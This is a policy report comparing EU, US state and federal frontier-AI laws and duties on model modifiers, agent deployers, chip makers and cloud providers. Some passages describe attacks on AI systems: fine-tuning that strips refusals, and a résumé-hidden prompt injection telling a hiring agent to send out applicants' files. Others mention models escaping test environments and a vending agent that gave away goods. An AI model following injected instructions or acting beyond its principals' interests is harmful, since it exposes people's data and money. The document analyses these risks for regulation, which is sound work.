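The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and California's law since January 2026. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws, whose first duties begin on 1 January 2027. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* explains that New York's legislature renegotiated its law, the RAISE Act, to match many of California's provisions. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes the remaining differences as minor but meaningful.

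| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting dates | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Trigger for the heaviest duties | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or designation | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | As in California | As in California |
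| Main duties | Test models, reduce systemic risks, secure the model | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of risk assessments | As in California, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state | As in New York |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
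| Yearly outside audit | No | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU also places lighter duties on providers of general-purpose models below the threshold. These providers must normally document how they built the model, give downstream firms the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

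The EU and California differ most in who decides what counts as safe enough. The EU Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Commission can judge whether they have done so. California lets each large developer write its own framework and then penalises it for breaking that framework. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends California's approach on the grounds that companies hold much of the technical expertise, and that their disclosures will give legislators better evidence for later rules. But a company can lower its legal risk under this approach by promising less. A promise to "consider" delaying a dangerous model, for example, is much harder to break than a promise to delay it.

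A developer with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million in the EU but at most $1 million per violation in California, which is 0.005% of its revenue. If California detected half of all violations, the expected penalty for each would be at most $500,000, which could be less than the cost of a thorough safety test. A publicised violation might cost the company much more in lost customers, but a legislature can't count on that.

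SB 53 requires every developer above 10²⁶ operations to publish basic information about its models and report serious incidents, but its civil penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The start-up in the earlier table would therefore face no civil penalty under the Act for ignoring these duties, although its employees could still sue if they suffered retaliation for reporting a danger.

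Audits were the most contested duty. To reduce opposition to SB 53, California's legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement but removed it after months of negotiations. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the removal partly to heavy industry influence. Illinois kept its requirement, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls its law the first in the United States to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The duty starts in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

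The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out how an audit would work. The developer hires and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see whatever it reasonably needs, including passages that the developer removed from its public documents. The auditor's report must describe any material failure to follow the rules. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

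These are sensible protections against an auditor who defers to the company, but the audit checks only whether the company did what the law and its own framework require. A company with a weak framework could pass and still release a dangerous model. The state can also see only a redacted version of the report, which limits how well it can check the auditor's work.

Illinois may still influence developers elsewhere. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier companies to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate. If they do, a developer that must pass an audit in Illinois may adopt the same procedures for all its US work.

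### Proposals in Congress

No federal law sets comparable duties as of early December 2026, but members of Congress have made several proposals. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July 2026, grew out of the Great American AI Act. It tied coverage to large investments in AI research, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested, and placed more requirements on bigger developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists independent audits, incident reporting and risk assessments among the bill's requirements.

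That version aimed to replace a patchwork of state rules with uniform national standards. Supporters of the earlier draft had also disagreed about replacing state rules. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Representative Lori Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act in November. The revised bill sets a federal floor and adds a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor without human help. Representative Jay Obernolte, who co-led the first version, has not formally joined the revised one.

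*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised bill with two others. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The federal proposals differ in how much they leave to developers. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both would rely on independent organisations to check the models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before developers used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models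 took against other people.

Approval before release would not have prevented the July incident, because OpenAI had not released the models. The SAFE AI Act's requirements begin earlier, but even a test before internal use can go wrong if the model can escape the test environment. A regulator therefore also needs rules on how developers isolate models during training and testing.

The SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Limits on capability growth would need a reliable measure of capability, so they would face the same difficulties as a capability trigger. Most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce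 Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately.

California may act first. Governor Gavin Newsom proposed on 18 November to give the state emergency shutdown powers, set minimum safety standards for developers, require outside oversight and limit recursive self-improvement, according to *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). These proposals would go well beyond SB 53, which does not let the state stop a developer from training or releasing a model.

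### Whether anyone can supervise even a few developers

Having only a few companies to supervise helps only if the supervisors understand what those companies are doing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement for government assessment is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. It suggests that, with about five frontier companies to assess, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from scratch. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) objected to the Illinois bill because nobody yet had the infrastructure to audit frontier developers credibly.

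Paying for supervision will probably be easier than finding enough experts who do not work for the large developers. The Illinois bill makes those developers share the cost of administering the law. If supervision cost $60 million a year and six developers split it equally, each would pay $10 million, which is small compared with the research budgets of the largest companies.

SB 53 leaves the use of outside experts largely up to the developer. A large developer must explain in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and disclose how much they were involved in assessing each model it releases. But the Act doesn't specify how much access these third parties should have.

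A developer that chooses its own assessors can replace them if it dislikes their findings. If several developers hire the same assessor, problems that its methods miss could go undetected at all of them. A regulator could reduce both risks by assigning a second team to repeat some of the most important tests with different methods.

Frontier developers may soon find it harder to refuse outside assessment. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House group called the SI Force has given them until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. If the auditors find a serious danger, someone will need the power to act on it. SB 53 would let California's Attorney General sue a developer that had misled the public or broken its own framework, but would not let the Attorney General stop a developer that had honestly disclosed the danger and followed a weak framework.

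## Duties on firms that modify, integrate or deploy models

A developer can test only the model it releases, but other firms may start modifying that model or building on it the same day. Regulators therefore have to decide how much to require of the thousands of downstream firms.

### How a modification changes the risk

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) covers anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another organisation's model. This includes firms that write software around a model so that it can plan or use tools, which means that many integrators count as downstream developers.

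Some modifications make a model more capable. Williams and colleagues cite research in which most techniques for improving a model after its original training raised test results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. In the same research, fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A company that improves a model's ability to find software flaws so that its customers can repair them also makes the model more useful to the attacker in Case B.

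Other modifications weaken the safeguards. Fine-tuning can cheaply undo a model's refusals while leaving most of its abilities intact. In one experiment, researchers secretly fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 through its API so that it would act on harmful instructions. Modifiers sometimes also weaken safeguards by accident when they train a model on common, harmless datasets.

Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few confirmed cases of real-world harm from modified models. They suggest this is partly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. Experiments have firmly established the risk, but nobody has a good estimate of how often it leads to harm in practice.

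### Guidance first and direct rules last

There are far too many modifiers for a regulator to give them all the same duties as developers. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. An agency with 120 inspectors would have to assign each inspector 150 of those organisations. Modifiers also range from hobbyists to multinationals. Some know too little about the original model to recognise a new danger, and compliance costs could drive small firms out of the market.

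Williams and colleagues therefore recommend starting with voluntary guidance. It could advise modifiers to choose well-documented models, avoid changes likely to increase risk, and report accidents. Guidance needs no new legislation and might influence what courts regard as reasonable care, but it will do little about people who remove safeguards on purpose.

The next proposal is to put duties on the original developer, which would have to consider how others might modify its model, work out which changes would be too dangerous, and guard against them where feasible. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can check customers' identities, limit what they may fine-tune and monitor the results. The developer can also leave a safety margin, for example by treating a model as dangerous when slightly below the level that would cause concern.

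These duties also have drawbacks. A cautious developer might ban useful modifications or store customers' conversations for longer than it needs to. A company could also set up a subsidiary to fine-tune its model on data that the parent is not allowed to use. Most of these measures are impractical for open-weight models, which modifiers can change most freely. For those models, the developer has to act before release, for instance by fine-tuning a copy itself to see how easily dangerous abilities emerge.

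Williams and colleagues would put duties directly on modifiers only if serious harm continued despite these steps. The rules would then cover only people who modified an already regulated model and either knowingly altered its safeguards in a significant way or had another reason to believe that they had created an unacceptable risk. Such reasons could include a warning from the developer, a large improvement on tasks used in high-risk fields, or heavy use of compute. These modifiers would register with an authority and show that the modified model was still acceptably safe.

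This order makes sense for models that run on a developer's servers. It is less convincing for open-weight models, because by the time there is evidence of harm, people will already have copies that nobody can recall.

### The EU's one-third guideline

The EU already treats some modifiers as providers of a new general-purpose model. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest treating a modifier as a provider if its modification uses more than one-third of the compute used to train the original model. The modifier's documentation duties then cover only the modification.

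Consider the model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which took about 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train. One-third of that is 3 × 10²⁴. If the vendor in Case A fine-tunes the model on 50 million tokens of hiring records, it uses about

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (50 × 10⁶) = 3 × 10¹⁹

operations, which is 100,000 times too few to make it a provider of the model. With chips rented at $2 an hour, as in the earlier example, the vendor would spend about $42 on computing. It would have to spend about $4.2 million to reach the threshold.

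If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original developer used, the guidelines set a substitute threshold. This is one-third of 10²⁵ operations for an original model that poses systemic risk and one-third of 10²³ for one that does not. The model in the example is just below the systemic-risk line, so its substitute threshold is about 3.3 × 10²², one-ninetieth of the threshold for a modifier that knows the true figure. A customer that modifies the model could therefore become a provider because the developer kept its compute figure secret.

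The guideline is fairly easy to apply and spares almost all small firms. Williams and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office expected it to cover very few modifiers. But the compute used in a modification is a poor guide to its danger, as four hypothetical modifiers of a regulated model illustrate.

| Modifier | Compute compared with the original training | Provider under the EU guideline? | Covered under Williams and colleagues' test? |
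|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring vendor | 0.0003% | No | Probably not |
| Hobbyist who deliberately removes the refusals | 0.0001% | No | Yes |
| Security firm that greatly improves the model's hacking skills | 1% | No | Probably |
| Company that teaches the model 20 more languages | 40% | Yes | Perhaps, because of the compute |

The EU guideline covers only the language company, which may be the least dangerous of the four. A criminal who removed a model's refusals would not register under the other test either, but some people remove refusals openly. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) selected models from Hugging Face, including some whose makers had removed the refusals or trained on harmful data. Other organisations may reuse such models without repeating the original safety training. A direct duty would give a regulator grounds to act against the publisher.

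### Whether upstream safeguards survive

Several experiments suggest that a developer's safeguards often weaken when a model is modified, which is a reason to place duties on the firms that modify it. In *SafeGene* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models from five families for ordinary tasks, and the average success rate of harmful requests rose from 32.2% to 39.9%. *NeST* (2026) reports a similar increase across ten models, from 44.5% to 53.8%. The safeguards were evidently far from complete even before the fine-tuning.

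The damage is often repairable. An add-on developed for the first of these experiments reduced the average to 28.4%, below its starting level, without making the models less accurate at their new tasks. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) conclude that whoever fine-tuned a model is typically best placed to measure and repair the damage, because it exists only in the modified version. Some repairs take seconds but require earlier versions of the model for comparison. Others repeat the fine-tuning with extra protections, which requires the modifier's data. This is a good argument for making modifiers retest their models, even if the developer has to supply the tests.

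Modifying a model can make it safer or less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the models they were adapted from. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its base model, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues found in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) that changing the test questions or the grading method could change the conclusion about how the same kind of fine-tuning affects safety. Some models answered dangerous requests with incoherent text, which automated graders could not judge reliably. If a law required modifiers to "preserve safety" without naming a test, each could choose one that its model passed.

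How much retesting is worthwhile depends on who can send requests to the model. In Case A, applicants submit résumés and employers see scores, so it matters little whether the underlying model has become more likely to explain how to carry out a cyberattack. It would matter a great deal if the vendor built a public chatbot on the same model.

The developer's choices also affect how well safeguards survive fine-tuning. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) found that refusals held up worse when the safety-training examples closely resembled the later fine-tuning data, and that upstream and downstream protections worked better together than either did alone. This evidence supports duties on both developers and modifiers, since a developer cannot know what data every modifier will use and may spend less on safety if it expects specialist modifiers to do the work.

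A safeguard can stop working after a model is modified and still make the modifier's own goals harder to meet. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) trained image models to tell land birds from water birds. They used the background of each picture, land or water, as a stand-in for a person's sex or race, and penalised the models for treating birds differently depending on the background. They then fine-tuned the models with various new fairness goals. The fine-tuned models did not reliably inherit the original fairness, but the original penalty still affected how much accuracy they had to give up to meet the new goals.

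In Case A, a fairness rule for the original developer might therefore fail to protect applicants while making it harder for the vendor to build a fair tool. The experiment used bird classifiers, which are much simpler than hiring tools, so it is better evidence that this can happen than that it usually does. The vendor should at least test the finished tool, whatever the developer promises about the original model.

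### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training could be a more durable safeguard than teaching the model to refuse. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the Chinese company Moonshot tried this by removing material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model released in October 2026. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

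The cuts therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3, which would not stop a persistent attacker. An attacker who tried three separate flaws, with an 81% chance of success on each, would succeed at least once 99.3% of the time, compared with 99.9% using the version without the cuts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the released model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes similar results for the released model and a leading closed model from June on three simulated networks.

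Moonshot's figures do not show how long the reduction would last. A modifier could train the model on the missing material, though having to find or write good examples might make this more work than removing a refusal. Seth and colleagues cite earlier work in which light fine-tuning restored dangerous behaviour that researchers had tried to make a model unlearn. Such behaviour may be harder to produce in a model that never saw the material, but a regulator should ask the developer to test this before release.

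The same release illustrates the risk that modifiers could pose. According to Kimi, Moonshot's product site, K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more computing spent on later training. That training more than doubled the hacking score even with the cuts. Any company with enough money could try something similar with another developer's open-weight model.

### The case for regulating uses

A hiring model affects an applicant only when an employer acts on its output, which fits the argument of Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay, *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*. Similarly, a model that writes an email encouraging a customer to open an attachment has no way to determine whether the attachment is an invoice or malicious software. An email service can scan the attachment, so the defence is better placed there.

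Regulators who accept this argument would set duties according to what people use AI for, as the EU AI Act partly does. The European Commission's *AI Act* says the law bans nine practices, including recognising people's emotions at work and, from December 2026, "nudification" apps. The law classes other uses as high-risk, such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. The same language model could be used in a hiring tool with many duties and a video game with almost none.

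Use-based rules are also better at catching faults that appear only in a finished product. Suppose an integrator connects an unmodified model to a program that extracts text from résumés, and the program drops the dates from any résumé with two columns. The model then underrates those applicants because they seem to have no experience. The developer could miss this fault even after months of testing the model, but the integrator could find it in an afternoon by running a few hundred résumés through the whole product.

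Rules on how models are used are less effective in Case B, because an attacker willing to break into a hospital's network is unlikely to obey them. Email services can scan attachments, but no comparable checkpoint covers every piece of software that a capable model might help someone attack.

### What the EU will require in Case A

The hiring tool in Case A is high-risk under the EU Act because it evaluates job applicants. The vendor is the tool's provider and the employer is the deployer.

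| | Vendor | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Assess and reduce risks, check the data for bias, test accuracy and security | Choose trained staff to oversee the tool |
| Information | Write technical documentation and instructions | Follow the instructions, tell applicants and workers about the tool |
| During use | Monitor performance and correct faults | Monitor the tool, suspend it if it seems dangerous |
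| Logs | Keep those it controls for at least six months | Keep those it controls for at least six months |
| Serious incidents | Report them to the authorities | Tell the vendor and the authorities |

The vendor must also confirm that the tool meets the Act's requirements before selling it, but for hiring tools it can do this without an outside assessor. The Act places most of the technical work on the vendor, which suits firms' abilities fairly well because thousands of employers could not each examine the training data.

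The employer's cutoff score is harder to fit into this scheme. In the earlier example, women got interviews at nine-tenths the rate of men when the cutoff was 50 points and at half the rate when it was 80. The vendor can test both cutoffs in advance, but the employer chooses between them. Some deployers must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it. This duty mainly covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and certain uses in credit and insurance, so most private employers are exempt.

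The vendor's instructions could fill the gap. If a vendor instructs employers to compare interview rates whenever they change the cutoff, an employer that fails to do so breaches its duty to follow the instructions. A regulator could therefore improve the behaviour of thousands of employers by checking the instructions of a few dozen vendors.

Small employers would still struggle to see a problem in their own figures. Suppose that 10 men and 10 women apply, and that each man has a 20% chance of an interview and each woman a 10% chance. Women would get at least as many interviews as men 38% of the time, by chance. If 50 such employers shared their results with the vendor, the combined figures would show about 100 interviews for men and 50 for women, a gap far too large to attribute to chance. Employers should therefore report their results and the vendor should analyse them, as long as the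 employers' jobs and cutoffs are similar enough to compare.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for hiring tools, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them. *Regulating AI Agents* gives two new start dates, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier applies to hiring tools and the later to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery. The Commission had proposed a delay partly because the technical standards that firms would follow were late.

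The delay gives vendors time to prepare, but applicants must meanwhile rely on older laws about discrimination and personal data. The effect may also last longer than the delay itself, because the Act generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A vendor could therefore launch a tool in November 2027 and avoid the high-risk duties as long as it made no significant changes to the design.

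### Colorado's lighter version

Colorado's new law starts on 1 January 2027, eleven months before the EU's duties for hiring tools, and it requires less. The 2024 act it replaced would have required employers to run a risk-management programme, assess the effects of their tools every year and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

Under the new law, the vendor in Case A must document the tool for employers. The employer must tell applicants about the tool and explain any decision against them. Small employers can afford to meet these duties, and applicants learn that software was involved, which they need to know before they can complain. But an employer could give every notice correctly without discovering that its cutoff had halved women's chances.

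Older discrimination law has to cover the rest. Under a long-standing rule of thumb in US employment law, a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate is a sign of possible discrimination. A cutoff of 50 passes this test, but a cutoff of 80 fails it. Rejected applicants would still need the figures for all applicants, which the employer holds.

Explanations can also mislead when several firms' models contribute to a decision. Hopkins and colleagues simulated chains of small models, each passing its output to the next, and compared an explanation of the whole chain with one pieced together from explanations of the separate models. The two explanations differed more as the chain grew longer or more models fed into each step. People who followed the pieced-together explanation generally had to change more about themselves to reverse a decision.

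An applicant might therefore spend a year gaining a qualification that made little difference. The vendor could give a better explanation by changing one detail of a résumé at a time and running each version through the whole tool, and the employer could explain its cutoff. Testing a résumé this way can take hundreds or thousands of runs, so the vendor would have a reason to choose the cheaper, less accurate method unless the law set a standard.

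### Agents with parts from several firms

Dividing duties becomes harder with AI agents, which carry out a series of actions, such as searching files or making payments, with little human supervision. Suppose the vendor in Case A replaces its scoring tool with an agent that also finds candidates, emails them and books interviews. The developer supplies the model, and the vendor writes the agent's standing instructions. Other companies supply the calendar and the job site, and the employer gives the agent access to its email and personnel files.

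An applicant hides a sentence in a résumé telling the agent to send the other applicants' files to an outside address. Suppose the developer has trained the model to ignore 95% of such instructions, and the vendor's filter independently removes 90% of them. One in 200 still gets through, but it can do damage only if the employer has let the agent send files outside the company.

The developer and vendor should therefore have to test their defences, and whoever sets the permissions should have to keep them narrow. Many small employers will accept the vendor's default settings, so the vendor should also have to make those restrictive.

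According to *Regulating AI Agents*, most agents count as AI systems under the EU AI Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent intended for recruitment would be high-risk, but a general office agent might not be, even though an employee could ask it to shortlist applicants. Using general-purpose AI for recruitment in this way can make the employer a provider, perhaps without the employer realising it.

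The Act also assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale and that its risks stay fairly stable. *Regulating AI Agents* recounts Anthropic's experiments with vending machines, which show why this is doubtful for agents. Anthropic's model Claude ran a machine in the company's office and lost money. A later version with better models and a second agent as "CEO" did much better there. When the same system ran a machine at the Wall Street Journal, it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A provider's tests in one workplace may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent will behave in another, so a deployer should start with a small budget and few permissions.

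An agent can also bring in firms that nobody chose in advance. Reed and colleagues distinguish between setting a goal, which the user does, and deciding how to achieve it, which the agent does. The agent may recruit other agents, some of them untrustworthy, and its behaviour may drift as it deals with more people. The employer in Case A could end up sharing applicants' data with a company it has never heard of.

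*Regulating AI Agents* concludes that requiring providers to disclose information does not solve this problem of split responsibility, and that occasional checks by regulators are not enough to oversee agents. A more direct rule would let the recruitment agent use only tools and other agents that the vendor or employer had approved. The vendor would test the approved combinations, and the employer would decide which of them could reach its files. The agent would be less flexible, but a company adding a new tool would at least know that it had to test the tool first.

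## Duties on chip makers, cloud providers and model-hosting sites

Rules for vendors and employers do nothing about an attacker who works alone, as the one in Case B might. But that attacker still needs computer chips, may rent them from a cloud company, and may download a model from a site such as Hugging Face. A law can require these suppliers to turn away or report dangerous customers, even though the suppliers did not cause the harm.

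Lawyers call such a supplier a gatekeeper. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) defines gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. An accountant, for example, can stop a fraud by refusing to approve false accounts. Banks must verify their customers' identities, and airlines must deny boarding to certain passengers.

### When a supplier should act as a gatekeeper

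Zittrain's *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (2006) lists Kraakman's four conditions for requiring gatekeepers to prevent other people's misconduct. First, the misconduct is serious and practicable penalties cannot deter it. Second, gatekeepers have too little reason to prevent it without a law. Third, gatekeepers can and will reliably prevent it, regardless of what wrongdoers want or where else they could buy. Fourth, legal rules can make gatekeepers detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost. Kraakman also counts the cost to innocent customers.

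Case B meets the first condition because the attacker may be anonymous or abroad. Case A mostly does not, because a regulator can identify and fine employers, so there is little reason to make cloud companies police hiring tools. Whether Case B meets the other conditions depends on the supplier.

| Condition | Chip maker | Compute provider | Hosting site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little reason to act without a law | Earns money from every sale | Earns money from every hour of use, but already protects its systems to keep customers | Wants many models and users, but also a good reputation |
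| Can stop the attacker reliably | Only if the attacker needs many new chips | Only if the attacker has to rent chips and other providers also refuse | Only before the attacker downloads the model |
| Can detect the danger at a reasonable cost | Can check who is buying, but not what they do later | Can recognise a large training run, but probably not a single attack | Can examine the model, but not how people use it |

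Kraakman also distinguishes three roles for gatekeepers. A whistleblower alerts the authorities, a bouncer refuses customers who fail a simple test, and a chaperone uses a close, continuing relationship to watch and influence a client. Chip makers can be bouncers, since checking a buyer against a sanctions list is simple. Compute providers can also be whistleblowers because they continuously measure their customers' usage. In Case B, the best chaperone is a developer that runs its own model and can read the requests. A cloud company could be a chaperone only by reading its customers' code and data.

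### Why chips are easier to control than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names four properties that make computing power easier to regulate than data, algorithms or trained models.

Suppliers can withhold chips, and a company that is refused them cannot make its own copies, whereas anyone who has a trained model can copy it almost for free.

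It is also easy to measure, because a regulator can multiply the number of chips by their speed and the hours they run. 100,000 of the chips in the earlier example, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would take about 29 days to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

Large amounts of computing power are hard to hide. A site with 100,000 chips would need 140 megawatts if each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, used 1.4 kilowatts. An electricity company would notice a customer of that size.

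Finally, the supply of advanced chips is concentrated, so a regulator could influence most of the new supply through ASML, which makes chip-making machines, and TSMC, which has roughly 90% of the advanced chip market. But manufacturers have no control over chips they have already sold, whatever their market share.

Sastry and colleagues discuss proposals that would change that, such as an international register of AI chips, physical limits on how many chips can work together, and hardware that needs several parties' approval before it starts a risky training run. They disagree among themselves about which of these are desirable, and some of the proposals still need fundamental research.

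The main objection to controls on chips is that they also restrict harmless uses. Sastry and colleagues would reduce the damage by exempting small-scale computing and chips not meant for AI, and by using such controls only for risks serious enough to justify acting in advance. Another option is to regulate access to rented chips instead. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, consider this more precise than export controls. An export ban affects every buyer in a country, but a cloud company could serve a hospital there while refusing a weapons laboratory.

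### The chip bills before Congress

The United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and Congress is close to tightening the rules. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December, and Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported that the House of Representatives could vote on it that week. The bill contains three measures on exports: the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026).

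The AI Overwatch Act would stop companies from selling chips as advanced as NVIDIA's Blackwell line to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The US government currently decides case by case whether to allow sales to China of the H200, which is one generation older. The Match Act deals with the machines that make chips.

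The Chip Security Act is meant to catch chip smuggling. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Secretary up to a year to require a security mechanism that can show whether someone has illegally diverted exported chips. The options include inspections, statements from the companies involved, and signals from the chips.

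One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. Suppose a company says its chips are in Singapore, and a server there sends each chip a message that only that chip can answer. A chip in the same city could reply within a few milliseconds. If the chip were in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, the reply would take at least 25 milliseconds, because no signal travels faster than light. A slow network could also delay the reply, so an inspector would still have to investigate.

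In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives privately said they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA has not confirmed this. Under the March version, the Commerce Department could choose inspections instead, so the Act could take effect even if tracking is infeasible.

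Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that the March version calls for "periodic" inspections, which need not be random. An operator who knew the date in advance could hide evidence or bring missing chips back for the day. The Commerce Department could largely solve this by making inspections unannounced.

These measures could make it harder for a hostile government to gather enough chips to train a model like the one in Case B. They would do little to stop an attacker who downloads an existing model and runs it on a few legally bought chips. Export controls may also encourage other countries to make their own chips.

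### Checking who rents computing power

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites a 2023 proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim to make US compute providers check the identity of customers who develop advanced AI, which banks call "know your customer". A provider would confirm a customer's legal identity, find out where it is based and who funds it, and compare the answers with sanctions lists. The provider would also need to find out who owns the business, because a criminal could pass a careless check by setting up a respectable-looking company.

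A threshold could exempt most customers. Suppose the checks began when a customer rented 1,000 chips for 30 days, enough for about 10²⁴ operations, or a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. At $2 per chip-hour, that rental would cost $1.44 million, so a student or a small software company would rent far less.

The United States came close to such a rule. In 2023, Executive Order 14110 called for compute providers to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models, and the Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in 2024. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to domestic customers using frontier-scale computing, because an American company could also develop a dangerous model. Ansari lists the order as revoked.

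### Four jobs for compute providers

Heim and colleagues propose that compute providers check customers' identities, secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers tell regulators, and help enforce the rules.

Security matters in Case B because an attacker who stole a model could run it without the developer's monitoring. Compute providers already lock and guard their buildings, update their hardware's built-in software and keep customers' systems separate. Heim and colleagues think that, if customers also protect their own accounts, these measures are probably sufficient against opportunistic thieves but not against well-funded, persistent experts. A law could set a higher standard for sites that hold frontier models, as existing rules do for health and defence data.

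Record-keeping is the easiest duty for cloud providers because they already measure use for billing. They would need to securely store records of who used how much computing and when. After an attack, investigators with a warrant could use these records to trace a rented server to a customer. Governments could also see overall trends from anonymous totals without learning any one company's plans.

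Verification requires the provider to check a customer's claims. Suppose a developer reports that it trained five small models, none large enough to trigger a legal duty. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably distinguish a large training run from other work and estimate how many operations it took, using information they mostly have already. Providers cannot currently check what data the developer used or whether it ran a required safety test without looking at its code and data. Further work on "confidential computing" might let the developer prove these facts without revealing anything else.

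A developer could also avoid detection by splitting its work among cloud providers. If it rented 1,000 chips from each of ten providers for 30 days, each provider would record about 10²⁴ operations, but the total would be just above 10²⁵. Splitting a single training run this way is difficult because training a large model normally requires chips in the same place. Still, a regulator would need providers to report in the same format so that it could add up their figures.

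Cloud providers enforce rules by limiting or cutting off a customer's access. A provider could refuse to start a very large training run until the developer proved that it had notified the government. Providers already cut off accounts easily, but stopping one particular model is much harder because they usually don't know which model a customer is running.

Screening customers for illegal training runs could flag many innocent companies. Suppose a provider has 5,000 large customers, one of which is hiding such a run. A detection program that catches 95% of these runs and wrongly flags 1% of other customers would probably catch the offender, but it would also flag about 50 innocent ones. The provider should therefore start by asking a flagged customer for an explanation, as a bank does with a suspicious payment. It could limit the customer's access during the investigation if the danger seemed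 serious.

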